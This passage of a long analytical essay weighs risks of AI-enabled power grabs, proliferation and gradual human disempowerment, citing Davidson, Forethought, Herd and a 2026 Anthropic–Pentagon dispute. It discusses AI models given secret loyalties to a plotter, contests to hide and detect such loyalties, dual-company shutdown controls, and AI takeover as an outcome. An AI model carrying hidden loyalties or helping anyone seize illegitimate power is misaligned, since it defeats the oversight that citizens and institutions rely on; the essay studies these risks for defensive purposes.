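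Preventing a power grab wouldn't rule out lock-in either. Countries could sign treaties that AI enforced forever, and a democracy could design its descendants to share the moral opinions of its present voters. MacAskill also thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever claimed them first might keep them indefinitely, even if no government ruled over everyone. A dictatorship adds a ruler who has a strong personal reason to entrench himself and no one to stop him.

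### The value of keeping options open

If nobody knows what the best future looks like, it seems wise to avoid irreversible choices. MacAskill thinks committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He hopes instead for what he calls viatopia, a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would face very little risk of extinction, contain many moral points of view and make major decisions thoughtfully.

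Being able to change course is valuable only if people are more likely to fix mistakes than to make new ones. Suppose a society starts with a 50% chance of having the right values. If its descendants would correct wrong values 40% of the time and abandon right ones 10% of the time, its chance of ending up right rises to 65%. If those two figures are reversed, the chance falls to 35%, and locking in the original values would have been better. Doubts about moral progress and AI persuasion matter most here. Anyone who shares Dai's fear that AI will wreck public reasoning should expect descendants to abandon right values more often, and so value keeping options open less.

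In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests giving major new laws and institutions an expiry date, perhaps after 20 years, so that they lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson told Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, used temporary terms successfully. They signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill would do the same for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space.

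Short delays might also grow into longer ones. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines the leading country pausing frontier AI development for one month as progress speeds up. At the end of the month, its leaders might decide they need another, and then several more. He also imagines a worldwide convention with one month to write a constitution. The convention could adopt temporary rules for a year and then meet again.

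Two readers saw problems with this. One warned that people who want fast progress might oppose even a one-month pause if its supporters openly hoped to extend it. The other said that a series of conventions, each setting rules for longer than the last, could itself be a slow form of lock-in. But this reader also noted that a pause grows only if the people involved come to want a longer one, whereas a dictator who extends his rule wants the same thing throughout.

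An expiry date on a ruler's powers works because someone else can refuse to renew them. A ruler with an obedient army of AI systems could sincerely announce that his powers would end in 20 years, but when the time came, only he could decide whether they did.

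## Whether stopping an early power grab only delays one

The worked example gave a 30% chance that someone would seize power later if nobody did so early. Some writers think the real chance is far higher. In their view, whoever controls a superintelligence could defeat everyone else, even if an earlier attempt had failed.

### Why concentration might be the default

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage, and that superintelligence would end this balance even if it did exactly what its operators wanted. Suppose DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence defeats the army. If Congress orders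 DARPA to give up control, DARPA can refuse, and Congress has even less recourse than the president. In the paper's view, whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first, democracy survives only as long as whoever controls the superintelligence allows it to.

A programme head of good character might never interfere with Congress, but his successor would have the same opportunity. The danger in this story comes from there being one owner, whereas in Herd's post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* it comes from there being many. In both cases the danger remains after any one attempt fails.

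Critics of the DARPA essay dispute that one actor would get so far ahead. Dozens of serious developers in rival countries are racing one another, which looks more like the start of a messy contest than of a monopoly. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not use it to establish stable government. The essay's reasoning would also have predicted that nuclear weapons would lead to dictatorship, but what followed was dangerous without being totalitarian. People inside the DARPA project might also leak the plan or sabotage it.

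Most of these examples are weaker than they look, because the stronger side still needed people. The United States depended on Afghan soldiers and officials, who could desert. A nuclear-armed state still needs people to police a city, even one it could destroy. AI that replaced soldiers, officials and engineers would remove this dependence, along with most of the potential whistleblowers. The point about rival developers is stronger, since a rival's AI could resist even if no human did.

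The replies also distinguish two meanings of superintelligence. A data centre full of artificial geniuses, perhaps with some military drones, would still need electricity and workers from its host country, so the government could cut it off. A system whose intellectual and physical abilities far exceeded those of the whole United States could ignore the government. But the replies suggest that such a system is 5 to 15 years away even on aggressive assumptions, which gives democracies some time to adapt.

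The essay itself describes two ways to avoid this outcome. One is slow progress, with many people controlling AI at every step and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. The essay considers this risky, because frontier models need supercomputers, companies have strong reasons not to give them away, and spreading them makes misuse easier. The other is a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses orders that would violate civil liberties. A small group would still control its training, so the law would have to require inspections of that training before the group became too powerful to inspect. The AI would also have to resist anyone who tried to change its commitment to democracy, so a mistake in its design could be permanent. "Strong default" therefore describes what happens if nobody solves these problems in time.

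### Whether the danger passes

Davidson expects the danger to rise and then fall. Asked in a July 2025 interview in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* whether the risk would be constant or temporary, he said, "I think we move through it." Once AI does much of the work of the economy, the government and the army, developers could program it to maintain a balance of power. A coup would then be about as hard as in a country where nobody would ever help a plotter, and democracy could end only if voters chose to end it. Nathan Labenz, who introduced the interview, described the risk as concentrated in the period when AI is extremely powerful but robust governance doesn't yet exist.

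Davidson's hope relies on the same property of AI that makes a dictatorship so hard to remove. An AI workforce that reliably follows its instructions could protect either a constitution or a tyrant. He and the pessimists can therefore agree that either constitutional government or dictatorship will become very stable, and disagree only about which will do so first.

In the same interview he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years at "10% or something". He guessed around 2% based only on existing political trends, without AI. On AXRP in August 2025, he again said 10% for the United States, but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a company leader would have to do something egregious, such as building secret loyalties into an AI system, and that the plan would then have to work. He gave each step about a 40% chance, or 16% for both, and added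 that the total should perhaps be higher because a head of state could also stage a coup.

Even if we knew the exact risk over 30 years, we wouldn't know the risk after that. A 10% risk over 30 years is equivalent to about 0.35% a year. If the annual risk stayed at that level, the total would reach about 30% over a century and 50% over two centuries, but if it fell to zero after year 30, the total would stay at 10%.

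The table compares two simple patterns. In one, the risk stays at 1% a year. In the other, it starts at 2% a year and falls smoothly, halving every five years.

| Years from the start | Total risk at a constant 1% a year | Total risk starting at 2% a year and halving every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 13.4% |

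For the first decade, the falling risk is more dangerous than the constant one. After that it adds very little to the total chance of a power grab, while the constant risk keeps adding up until a power grab is almost certain. The total for the falling risk is somewhat higher, about 18%, if it drops in steps, staying at 2% a year for five years, then 1% a year for the next five, and so on. After only ten years, observers could hardly tell from the number of coups which pattern they were in, so they would have to look at whether the safeguards were getting stronger.

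History gives some reason to doubt that the risk will fall to almost nothing. Democracy has been more the exception than the rule, as 80,000 Hours notes in an interview with Davidson. But past dictatorships also fell, and neither pattern has to continue once AI can keep a government in place.

The risk could also decline in one country but not in others. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia are at very high risk because their leaders have already taken at least half the steps towards total control, and he admitted that it sometimes feels hopeless. American companies could refuse to sell AI to such governments, but he worries that this would only help until China built its own and sold it to other autocracies. In one of his scenarios, the United States remains a democracy through the dangerous period, but China develops powerful AI a few years later and Xi Jinping uses it to make his rule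 permanent. That would be a permanent loss for the world, but not a global power grab as long as other countries could resist Chinese domination. In another scenario, the United States is so far ahead that it installs its allies in foreign governments, for example by selling India AI systems that are secretly loyal to American interests. An America that had protected its own democracy could then cause power grabs elsewhere.

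### Early and later rulers

Preventing an early power grab can be worthwhile even if a later one is likely. If the later ruler would be no worse than the early one, delay gives people more years of freedom. The argument against prevention holds only if later rulers would be worse or the other alternatives are bad.

In the worked example, an early power grab was worth 0.375 and a later one 0.27. The other three alternatives (a muddled outcome, an AI takeover and a shared outcome) averaged 0.425. The next table keeps that average fixed and changes only the chance of a later power grab and the quality of the later rulers.

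| Chance of a later power grab | Value of prevention if later rulers are worse (0.27) | Value of prevention if later rulers are like early ones (0.375) |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.405 | 0.419 |
| 40% | 0.363 | 0.405 |
| 100% | 0.27 | 0.375 |

If later rulers are worse than early ones, stopping an early power grab is better only while the chance of a later one is below about 32%. That chance totals about 13% if the risk falls over time, but it exceeds the threshold within 50 years if the risk stays constant. If later rulers are like early ones, stopping the early power grab is never worse, even when a later one is certain.

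There are good reasons to fear that later rulers would be worse. If the first people with the opportunity turn it down because they respect the law, whoever eventually takes it will probably respect the law less. If safeguards defeat several attempts, the person who succeeds may be unusually deceptive or ruthless, which fits the evidence on how struggles for power select people. That person might also win only after a war. Davidson expects company leaders to rule more competently than heads of state, although he thinks some of them are too dogmatic to take good advice. This is another reason to prefer an early usurper if the early one is likely to be a company leader and a later one a head of state, but a head of state could also be first.

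But a later ruler might have less power. The first group to control a superintelligence might have no rivals with comparable AI. By the time of a later attempt, several companies and governments might have their own systems, and anyone who seized only some of them would have to bargain with whoever controlled the rest. Davidson thinks rule by ten people would be very bad but much better than rule by one, because a wider range of moral views would be represented and extreme positions would meet some opposition.

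Strong safeguards could both select for a more ruthless usurper and leave him less to seize. Which effect is larger depends on whether he wins completely. A usurper who controlled every important AI system could cancel the audits and dismiss the other suppliers, leaving his subjects with a more ruthless ruler and no protection from him. Safeguards against later rulers are therefore most useful if they can survive a partly successful coup.

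### What safeguards would have to do

Davidson points out that if 10% of military AI were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter could win, just as a few battalions have won in the past while the rest of the army stayed out of the way. An AI that only refuses unlawful orders might therefore fail to stop a coup. Some systems would have to act against one, but a robot army that decided for itself who the lawful ruler was and fought for him would also be dangerous.

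Davidson suggested a more modest arrangement on AXRP, in which one company's AI could control each military robot and another company's AI could shut the robot down. The second AI would only need to recognise a serious breach and stop the robot, not choose a government. The two companies could also search each other's models for secret loyalties. Because they would have trained their models separately, a secret loyalty in one model would be little reason to expect the same loyalty in the other.

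Nobody knows how reliably such searches would work. Davidson proposes testing them through contests in which one team tries to hide a loyalty in a model and another tries to detect it. Researchers could vary how much of the training the first team controls and how much of the data and code the second team sees, to learn which rules favour detection. In the July 2025 interview, he said he knew of no outside testing organisation working on this. Imperfect tests might still deter a company leader from hiding a loyalty, because someone could invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model.

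Training AI to obey the law also has gaps. Davidson is not confident that current American law would forbid a robot army that simply obeyed the president, since the people who wrote the Constitution never considered one. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the opposite worry, that people can follow the law too closely. The American colonies broke the law when they left Britain. If California tried to secede illegally but with broad public support, an AI military would act on whatever answer its developers had built into it, perhaps without thinking about the question. Davidson suggested that the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. This would leave room for judgement, and would still give the right answer if the judges had joined the power grab.

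Forethought wants developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave and into their contracts with governments. It recommends security strong enough to stop a developer's own senior executives from tampering with a model, and technical expertise in both the legislature and the executive, so that neither has to rely on the other's account of what the AI can do. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it answers that no one person could remove some of them, such as contract terms that the software itself enforces, and that leaders may not think of seizing power unless an easy opportunity appears.

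### Which way the constraints moved in 2026

The US government's dispute with Anthropic tested whether an AI supplier could hold a government to limits on how it uses the supplier's model. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. The Defense Department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it demanded to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology in their work for the department.

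Both limits bear on the risk of a coup, because surveillance of citizens and autonomous weapons would be especially useful to a head of state who wanted to rule by force. The courts disagreed about whether the government could punish Anthropic for insisting on them. In August, a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation under another law. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the main one by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

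The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to withhold functions the military needed. This resembles Forethought's worry about company leaders who build hidden loyalties into military AI, and a government would be foolish to ignore it. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). If courts treat open limits and secret sabotage alike, developers have less reason to be open.

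An AI that refused only unlawful orders would not, in principle, conflict with a demand for all lawful uses. The dispute would then be over who decides what is lawful, and a government that wanted obedient AI could claim that authority. Davidson saw this difficulty in 2025. He thought it was not really legitimate for private companies to constrain the government, but he still wanted them to negotiate some protection against coups. He suggested justifying monitoring as a way to catch AI that misbehaves by accident, because it would also catch officials who gave the AI illegal orders.

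In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

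A separate episode in June showed how quickly the government could act against a developer. On Friday 12 June, it imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it could not check their nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

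This is somewhat reassuring about company leaders, because a government that can cut off a company's customers the same day still has a lot of power over it. But a company that planned a coup would use private copies of its AI, which a ban on outside users would not affect. The episode is more worrying when it comes to heads of state, because a similar order that exempted government users could give officials the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Bove (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That could mean ordinary security fixes or changes that favour the officials in office, and the public would need to know which.

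Developers have also published rules about concentrating power. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude instructs the model not to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, and to refuse even if Anthropic itself asks. These rules are close to what Forethought recommended, and a model that followed them would be little help to a group trying to seize power. But the company that writes the rules also trains the model and can change both, so outsiders need a way to check that the model in use still follows them.

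The year's events suggest that the government gained power over AI companies faster than anyone gained power over the government. That may make a coup by a company's leaders less likely, but most of the risk in nonplus's forecast already involved a head of government. Having several AI suppliers protects an army against secret loyalties in one company's AI, but it also lets a government replace the supplier with the strictest limits. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so its competitors now know that such limits can be expensive.

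## What happens if no one takes control

In the worked example, a future without an early power grab had a 30% chance of becoming a muddled outcome, valued at 0.3. That outcome covers two very different dangers. Powerful AI could spread to so many people that some use it to kill on a huge scale. Or the world could stay peaceful and grow rich while most people gradually lose their influence over it.

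### Powerful AI in many hands

Herd prefers concentrated power mainly because he fears proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to many people. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes the worst case, which he calls a "recipe for ruin". This is a cheap, simple set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably find one eventually, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner even if it obeyed its users perfectly. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would also obey a doomsday cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which tried in the 1980s and 1990s to acquire weapons that could kill nearly everyone.

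Nielsen offers no proof, and says people's views on this depend heavily on their training. Physicists and chemists have a sense, which many economists lack, of how much destructive potential may remain undiscovered in the physical world. Before anyone understood nuclear chain reactions, it would have seemed absurd that two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together.

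In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that a world with many powerful AIs would need a defence against every weapon they could invent. Suppose AI makes 20 new kinds of weapon possible, and defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each one. If these chances are independent, defenders stop all 20 only about 36% of the time. Even with a 99% chance against each, at least one weapon gets through almost one time in five. Herd also expects the weapons to keep changing, so the balance between attack and defence would never settle, and whoever struck first might have a large advantage.

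cousin_it replies that the ability to threaten the whole world is a moving target, because the world's defences improve with the same technology. Someone else's AI can design a cure for a home-made virus, police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a security agency's AI can stop a cyberattack. He sees no historical trend towards mass killing by small groups. Only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons, and powerful countries have always been able to kill enormous numbers of people, as the Mongols did. He thinks a small group's most likely weapons are ones that copy themselves, such as viruses and internet worms, and that society's "immune systems" against these are getting better. He admits that someone might still invent a device that could destroy the world from a basement. But a stronger AI elsewhere might think of it first and find a way to prevent it, and he considers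 the danger from overlords much more certain.

He is right that the 20 chances in the calculation would not be independent. Clean indoor air, for example, protects people against many different germs, so one good defence could deal with several weapons. But defenders also have to finish in time. Nielsen notes that the effect of a missile shield depends greatly on whether a country builds it before or after its rivals have long-range missiles. He also worries about weapons that would be very hard to defend against, whatever else people had invented. The only protection against those might be to avoid the research that leads to them.

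### Deterrence and policing

Countries with nuclear weapons have avoided using them on one another partly because each expects retaliation. Commenting on *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar's forum post introducing her article on extreme power concentration, Herd argued that this works only because there are so few such countries. Herd argued that with many more actors, some would be terrorists who wanted to use their weapons, and others would misjudge their rivals or fail to reach a deal. If each actor had a 0.1% chance a year of using a weapon of mass destruction, the chance that at least one would do so is about 0.9% a year with nine actors, the number of nuclear-armed states today, and about 63% with 1,000. Herd thinks deterrence might still help for a while, but not once AI keeps inventing new weapons and people have spread into space, where they would be harder to find and punish.

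Governments could also control the materials that weapons require, as they do now with uranium and plutonium. The reader doubted this would be enough, because a weapon's price has little to do with how many people it can kill. An engineered disease could cost far less than a nuclear bomb and kill hundreds of millions of people instead of destroying one city. The reader's main example was mirror life, organisms that immune systems might fail to recognise because their molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary living things. If stopping mirror life meant monitoring every laboratory on Earth, including hidden ones, restricting the AI that could design it might be easier.

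Restricting AI also requires power. As computing becomes more efficient, people could train dangerous systems or build weapons at smaller, better hidden sites, and inspectors would have to watch more and more of the world. Herd calls the result a panopticon, after the prison in which a guard can see every cell. Whoever ran it would have so much power that spreading AI widely would have achieved little. The reader on the forum similarly concluded that one or a few governments would need a near-monopoly on the most powerful AI to enforce the rules. Someone who replied agreed that some concentration is probably necessary, but was unsure how much.

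Training a frontier model currently takes huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and a government can find these without reading anybody's messages. The case for universal surveillance rests on the assumption that dangerous AI will one day run on small machines anyone can hide. If that takes several decades, there is time to build defences and institutions first.

### Evidence on attack and defence

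Evidence from cyber security partly supports cousin_it's view. In August 2025, DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The finalists together found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. Software companies can run such systems on their own code before release, when attackers can't yet see it. But the same skills help attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Newer models are better at both defence and attack, so security depends heavily on how quickly people install patches, which may take months at a hospital with old equipment.

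Biology looks worse for defenders. Researchers once accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and Nielsen reports that later work essentially perfected this, even against vaccinated mice. AI might design a vaccine against a new disease within hours, but people would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them. The first widely authorised Covid vaccines arrived about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. cousin_it's example of a cure from somebody's basement leaves out most of this work.

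Defenders can also try to prevent anyone from making a dangerous organism. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on an update that caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. The researchers found this weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it, which is what cousin_it hopes will usually happen. The remaining 3% could matter a great deal if an attacker needs only one success.

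The time defenders have also depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it once it is released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged by about three months on average. If that still holds when AI becomes able to design new weapons, defenders will have about three months before everyone has access to that ability. The lag could be longer for the most dangerous abilities, because governments may forbid companies to release models that have them. Herd takes the US government's sudden restriction of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a sign that truly frontier AGI will never be widely available.

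Herd still wants open models to remain legal for now. A commenter asked why anyone should accept open models with superhuman skill in biological weapons, given the deaths they would cause. Herd answered that he would rather they lacked that skill, and that developers might prevent it by leaving large parts of biology out of the training data. But he thinks people need some AI that neither companies nor the government can switch off, since closed models would be useless for resisting whoever controlled them.

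### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control of the future even if nobody built a new weapon. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy and have less and less say in its direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food, land and energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for them.

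The process would probably begin with jobs. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers as pay, so the economy consists largely of people making things for one another. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that lets them influence what companies produce. Companies that keep human staff are slower and have to pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules that don't apply to AI. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to keep humans in those jobs later. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. Voters who wait for wages to fall before demanding protection might therefore act too late.

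Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Their early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. What people wrote about Sydney online entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern of behavior can pass from one AI model to another through human culture.

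People might not object to such changes. *Memetic Capture* points out that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. A slow shift in tastes and values can be harder to recognise as a problem than losing a job, because people may feel only that they now want different things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that this could start before AI works independently. People who work with AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone. If they let the assistants make most of the judgements about values, more and more important work will reflect values that humans working alone would not have chosen.

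Governments face the same pressure to hand over decisions. Politicians may ask AI which laws to pass and then have it write them, until the law becomes too complex for citizens to follow without AI help. AI that can predict protests would also let a government stop them before they start. Generals will want AI because it is faster and possibly cheaper than soldiers, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The paper suggests that each country might do best to insist that its enemies keep humans in charge of their weapons. It says human control helped avert nuclear war because people could disobey, and raises the question of whether military AI could allow the same.

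Kulveit and colleagues warn that an obvious solution, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. A citizen who lives on public money has little bargaining power if the government decides to cut it.

### Checks that survive on paper

Kulveit and colleagues describe a world that no human controls, but Hadshar thinks it more likely that a small elite ends up in control without staging a coup. In an interview recorded in December 2025, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she did not expect countries like the United States to abolish elections. Instead, party insiders would choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies, and the candidates would compete by promising bigger payments to people without jobs. Voters would accept this because they were getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs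 would decide foreign policy and investment, and would shape what people believed about issues such as whether AI deserves rights.

In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar tells a longer story about an imaginary company, Apex AI. In 2029 it develops AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and the US government merges the country's AI projects to stay ahead of China. Apex gets three of the nine seats on the council in charge and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2032, AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, but he gives up when the council's models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers defend it, because most of them are weaker versions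 of models from the two merging companies. By 2035, Apex's executives could seize full control, but they don't because every important decision already goes their way.

Almost everyone loses in this story, including many people who are powerful today, so you would expect them to resist. Hadshar agrees that this is the best objection to her view, but answers that events may move faster than courts and parliaments can respond, wars and unemployment may distract people, and large profits may keep other rich people quiet. It may also be hard to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent loss of power. She expects ambitious people to exploit all this deliberately. A group of rulers that formed this way would probably be larger than one that seized power in a coup, because no one would have forced the others out.

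In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual decline leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues, he says, include only feedback that makes things worse, although frightened workers and voters could organise and change the outcome. People might react to what they expect AI to do, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. This makes a steady loss of power less likely, but Jedlička thinks reversals and sudden breaks are possible, including major social conflict. An ambitious leader could use such a crisis to justify taking emergency powers.

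### Whether loyal AI would keep people in charge

It's not obvious why owners would lose control of AI that does what they want. In a forum exchange about Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one critic argued that if AI was reliably obedient, some humans would stay in charge. The critic reasoned that shareholders want to keep their power, and they can do so by ordering their AI to make all the business decisions while they decide how to spend the profits. They wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone or understand every decision.

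Another participant answered by imagining two rival groups. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B gives the same order but adds that its human members must remain in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, A should win, and its humans will have lost control. The critic replied that B's AI could compete just as hard and let the humans decide later how to use what it gained. B would only have to keep its people alive, which is cheap, since feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of world output.

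This reply is convincing about owners, as long as the AI is obedient, but it is much less comforting for people who own no AI. One commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month, one on a person and five AI workers and the other on ten AI workers. If each AI worker does as much as the person, the second company produces two thirds more, and investors will prefer it. The first company's owner can stay in control by firing the person. The critic accepted that nearly everybody might lose their job and did not think the typical person should find the argument reassuring.

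Voters could still outnumber the owners and tax them heavily. For this to work, officials and their AI systems would have to obey laws that the owners dislike, and voters would need advice from AI that the owners have not biased. Loyal AI for every citizen would help with the advice, but not much with enforcement if the AI systems in charge of the police and the army took orders from somebody else. The objection therefore works well against the claim that all humans will lose power, but poorly against Hadshar's view that most of them will.

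### Rulers who compete with one another

The owners of powerful AI might also fight among themselves. cousin_it thinks this would be bad for everybody else, because a ruler who spends money on ordinary people has less left for the competition, so the winners would be those who care about people the least. He also doubts there will ever be enough for everyone, since rivals can use up any amount of wealth trying to get ahead of one another. Herd expects such a contest to be fairly short, arguing that rulers can't keep building weapons forever without using them. He also thinks a gift of 1% would still be plenty.

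A calculation shows when each of them would be right. Suppose two rulers reinvest everything and their economies double every year. If one spends enough on his people to lower his growth from 100% to 99% a year, his economy will still be 78% as large as his rival's after 50 years. If he spends enough to lower it to 90%, his economy will be only 8% as large. A ruler can therefore give his people a little during a long contest and stay close to his rival, but giving generously would leave him far behind unless the two agree on a limit. Growth can't continue at this speed for long, because the rulers would run out of land and energy on Earth. The pressure should ease once neither ruler can gain much by saving more.

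Even a small disadvantage could be decisive if two sides were almost equal and the stronger one could destroy the other. Herd thinks it fairly unlikely that several near-equals could coexist for long, because the leaders would sabotage everyone else's AI projects. But he finds it fairly plausible that the United States and China could remain in balance, with nuclear weapons deterring each from sabotaging the other. Each government would then have a strong reason to keep improving its AI, and could use the threat from its rival to justify more control at home.

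### How bad a muddle would be

For people alive now, the spread of weapons is clearly the worse danger. The critic who expected owners to keep control thought it quite plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during the rise of superintelligence, even if AI obeyed its users. Under relative disempowerment, people might live comfortably, with good health care, plenty of money and no work, and some would not miss politics. Those who value self-government for its own sake would still lose something important, and everyone would be in danger if the system later stopped providing for them.

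In the long run, however, survivors of a biological attack might rebuild and learn from what had happened, and the critic doubted that biological weapons would kill everyone. A rich world that nobody steers could instead waste almost everything it might have achieved, because most of its resources would go to activities with no value to anyone. The crucial question is whether this lack of control lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A country whose citizens could still switch off its AI systems after ten bad years would not meet this definition.

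If no one seizes power, many scenarios would probably still end in rule by a few people. A government could gain control while policing dangerous AI, one competitor could defeat the others, or an elite like Apex's executives could form gradually. The reader on the forum expected the United States and China to shut everyone else out more or less by default, to prevent terrorism and keep their lead. But 80,000 Hours notes that competition between companies could keep giving ordinary people better AI, and that AI could make it easier to combine millions of people's preferences into a decision. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely each outcome is.

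The next table therefore uses illustrative numbers again. It splits the muddled outcome into four endings and shows how the result changes if destruction or recovery is more likely. Rule by a few has the same value here as a later power grab had in the worked example.

| How the muddle ends | Value | Middle case | More destruction | More recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation is destroyed | 0 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
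| A few people rule permanently | 0.27 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Nobody ever regains control | 0.1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A shared outcome emerges | 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Value of the muddled outcome** | | **0.288** | **0.208** | **0.368** |
| **Total without an early power grab** | | **0.375** | **0.351** | **0.399** |

An early power grab was worth 0.375, so the two sides are almost equal in the middle case. Moving ten percentage points from recovery to destruction makes the early power grab look better, and moving them the other way makes it look worse. Rule by a few is the most likely ending in all three columns, but these differences depend only on how often a muddled world destroys itself and how often it recovers.

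### A few powerful systems under broad control

Some proposals try to limit the spread of dangerous AI without letting one person or a small group rule. The reader on the forum suggested keeping the number of superintelligences small and sharing political control over them more widely. For example, Congress might vote on a system's priorities, or the system might consult a digital stand-in for every voter. The reader thought most of the danger of a coup would come from the project's leaders early on, so the legislature would need to monitor them and have the power to stop them.

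For this to work, the AI would have to refuse orders that lacked the required approval, even from the people who trained it. Outsiders would have to check its training for secret loyalties. Legislators would also need advice from AI supplied by someone outside the project, or they could end up like the president in the Apex story, who gave in after seeing a forecast from models that Apex controlled. A commenter on Herd and cousin_it's debate half-seriously suggested putting the servers on the Moon, where secret tampering would be hard. It might be more practical to divide the necessary passwords among institutions that distrust one another. Even then, somebody would have to repair the system when it failed, and that person could be tempted to make other changes as well.

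### A multinational project

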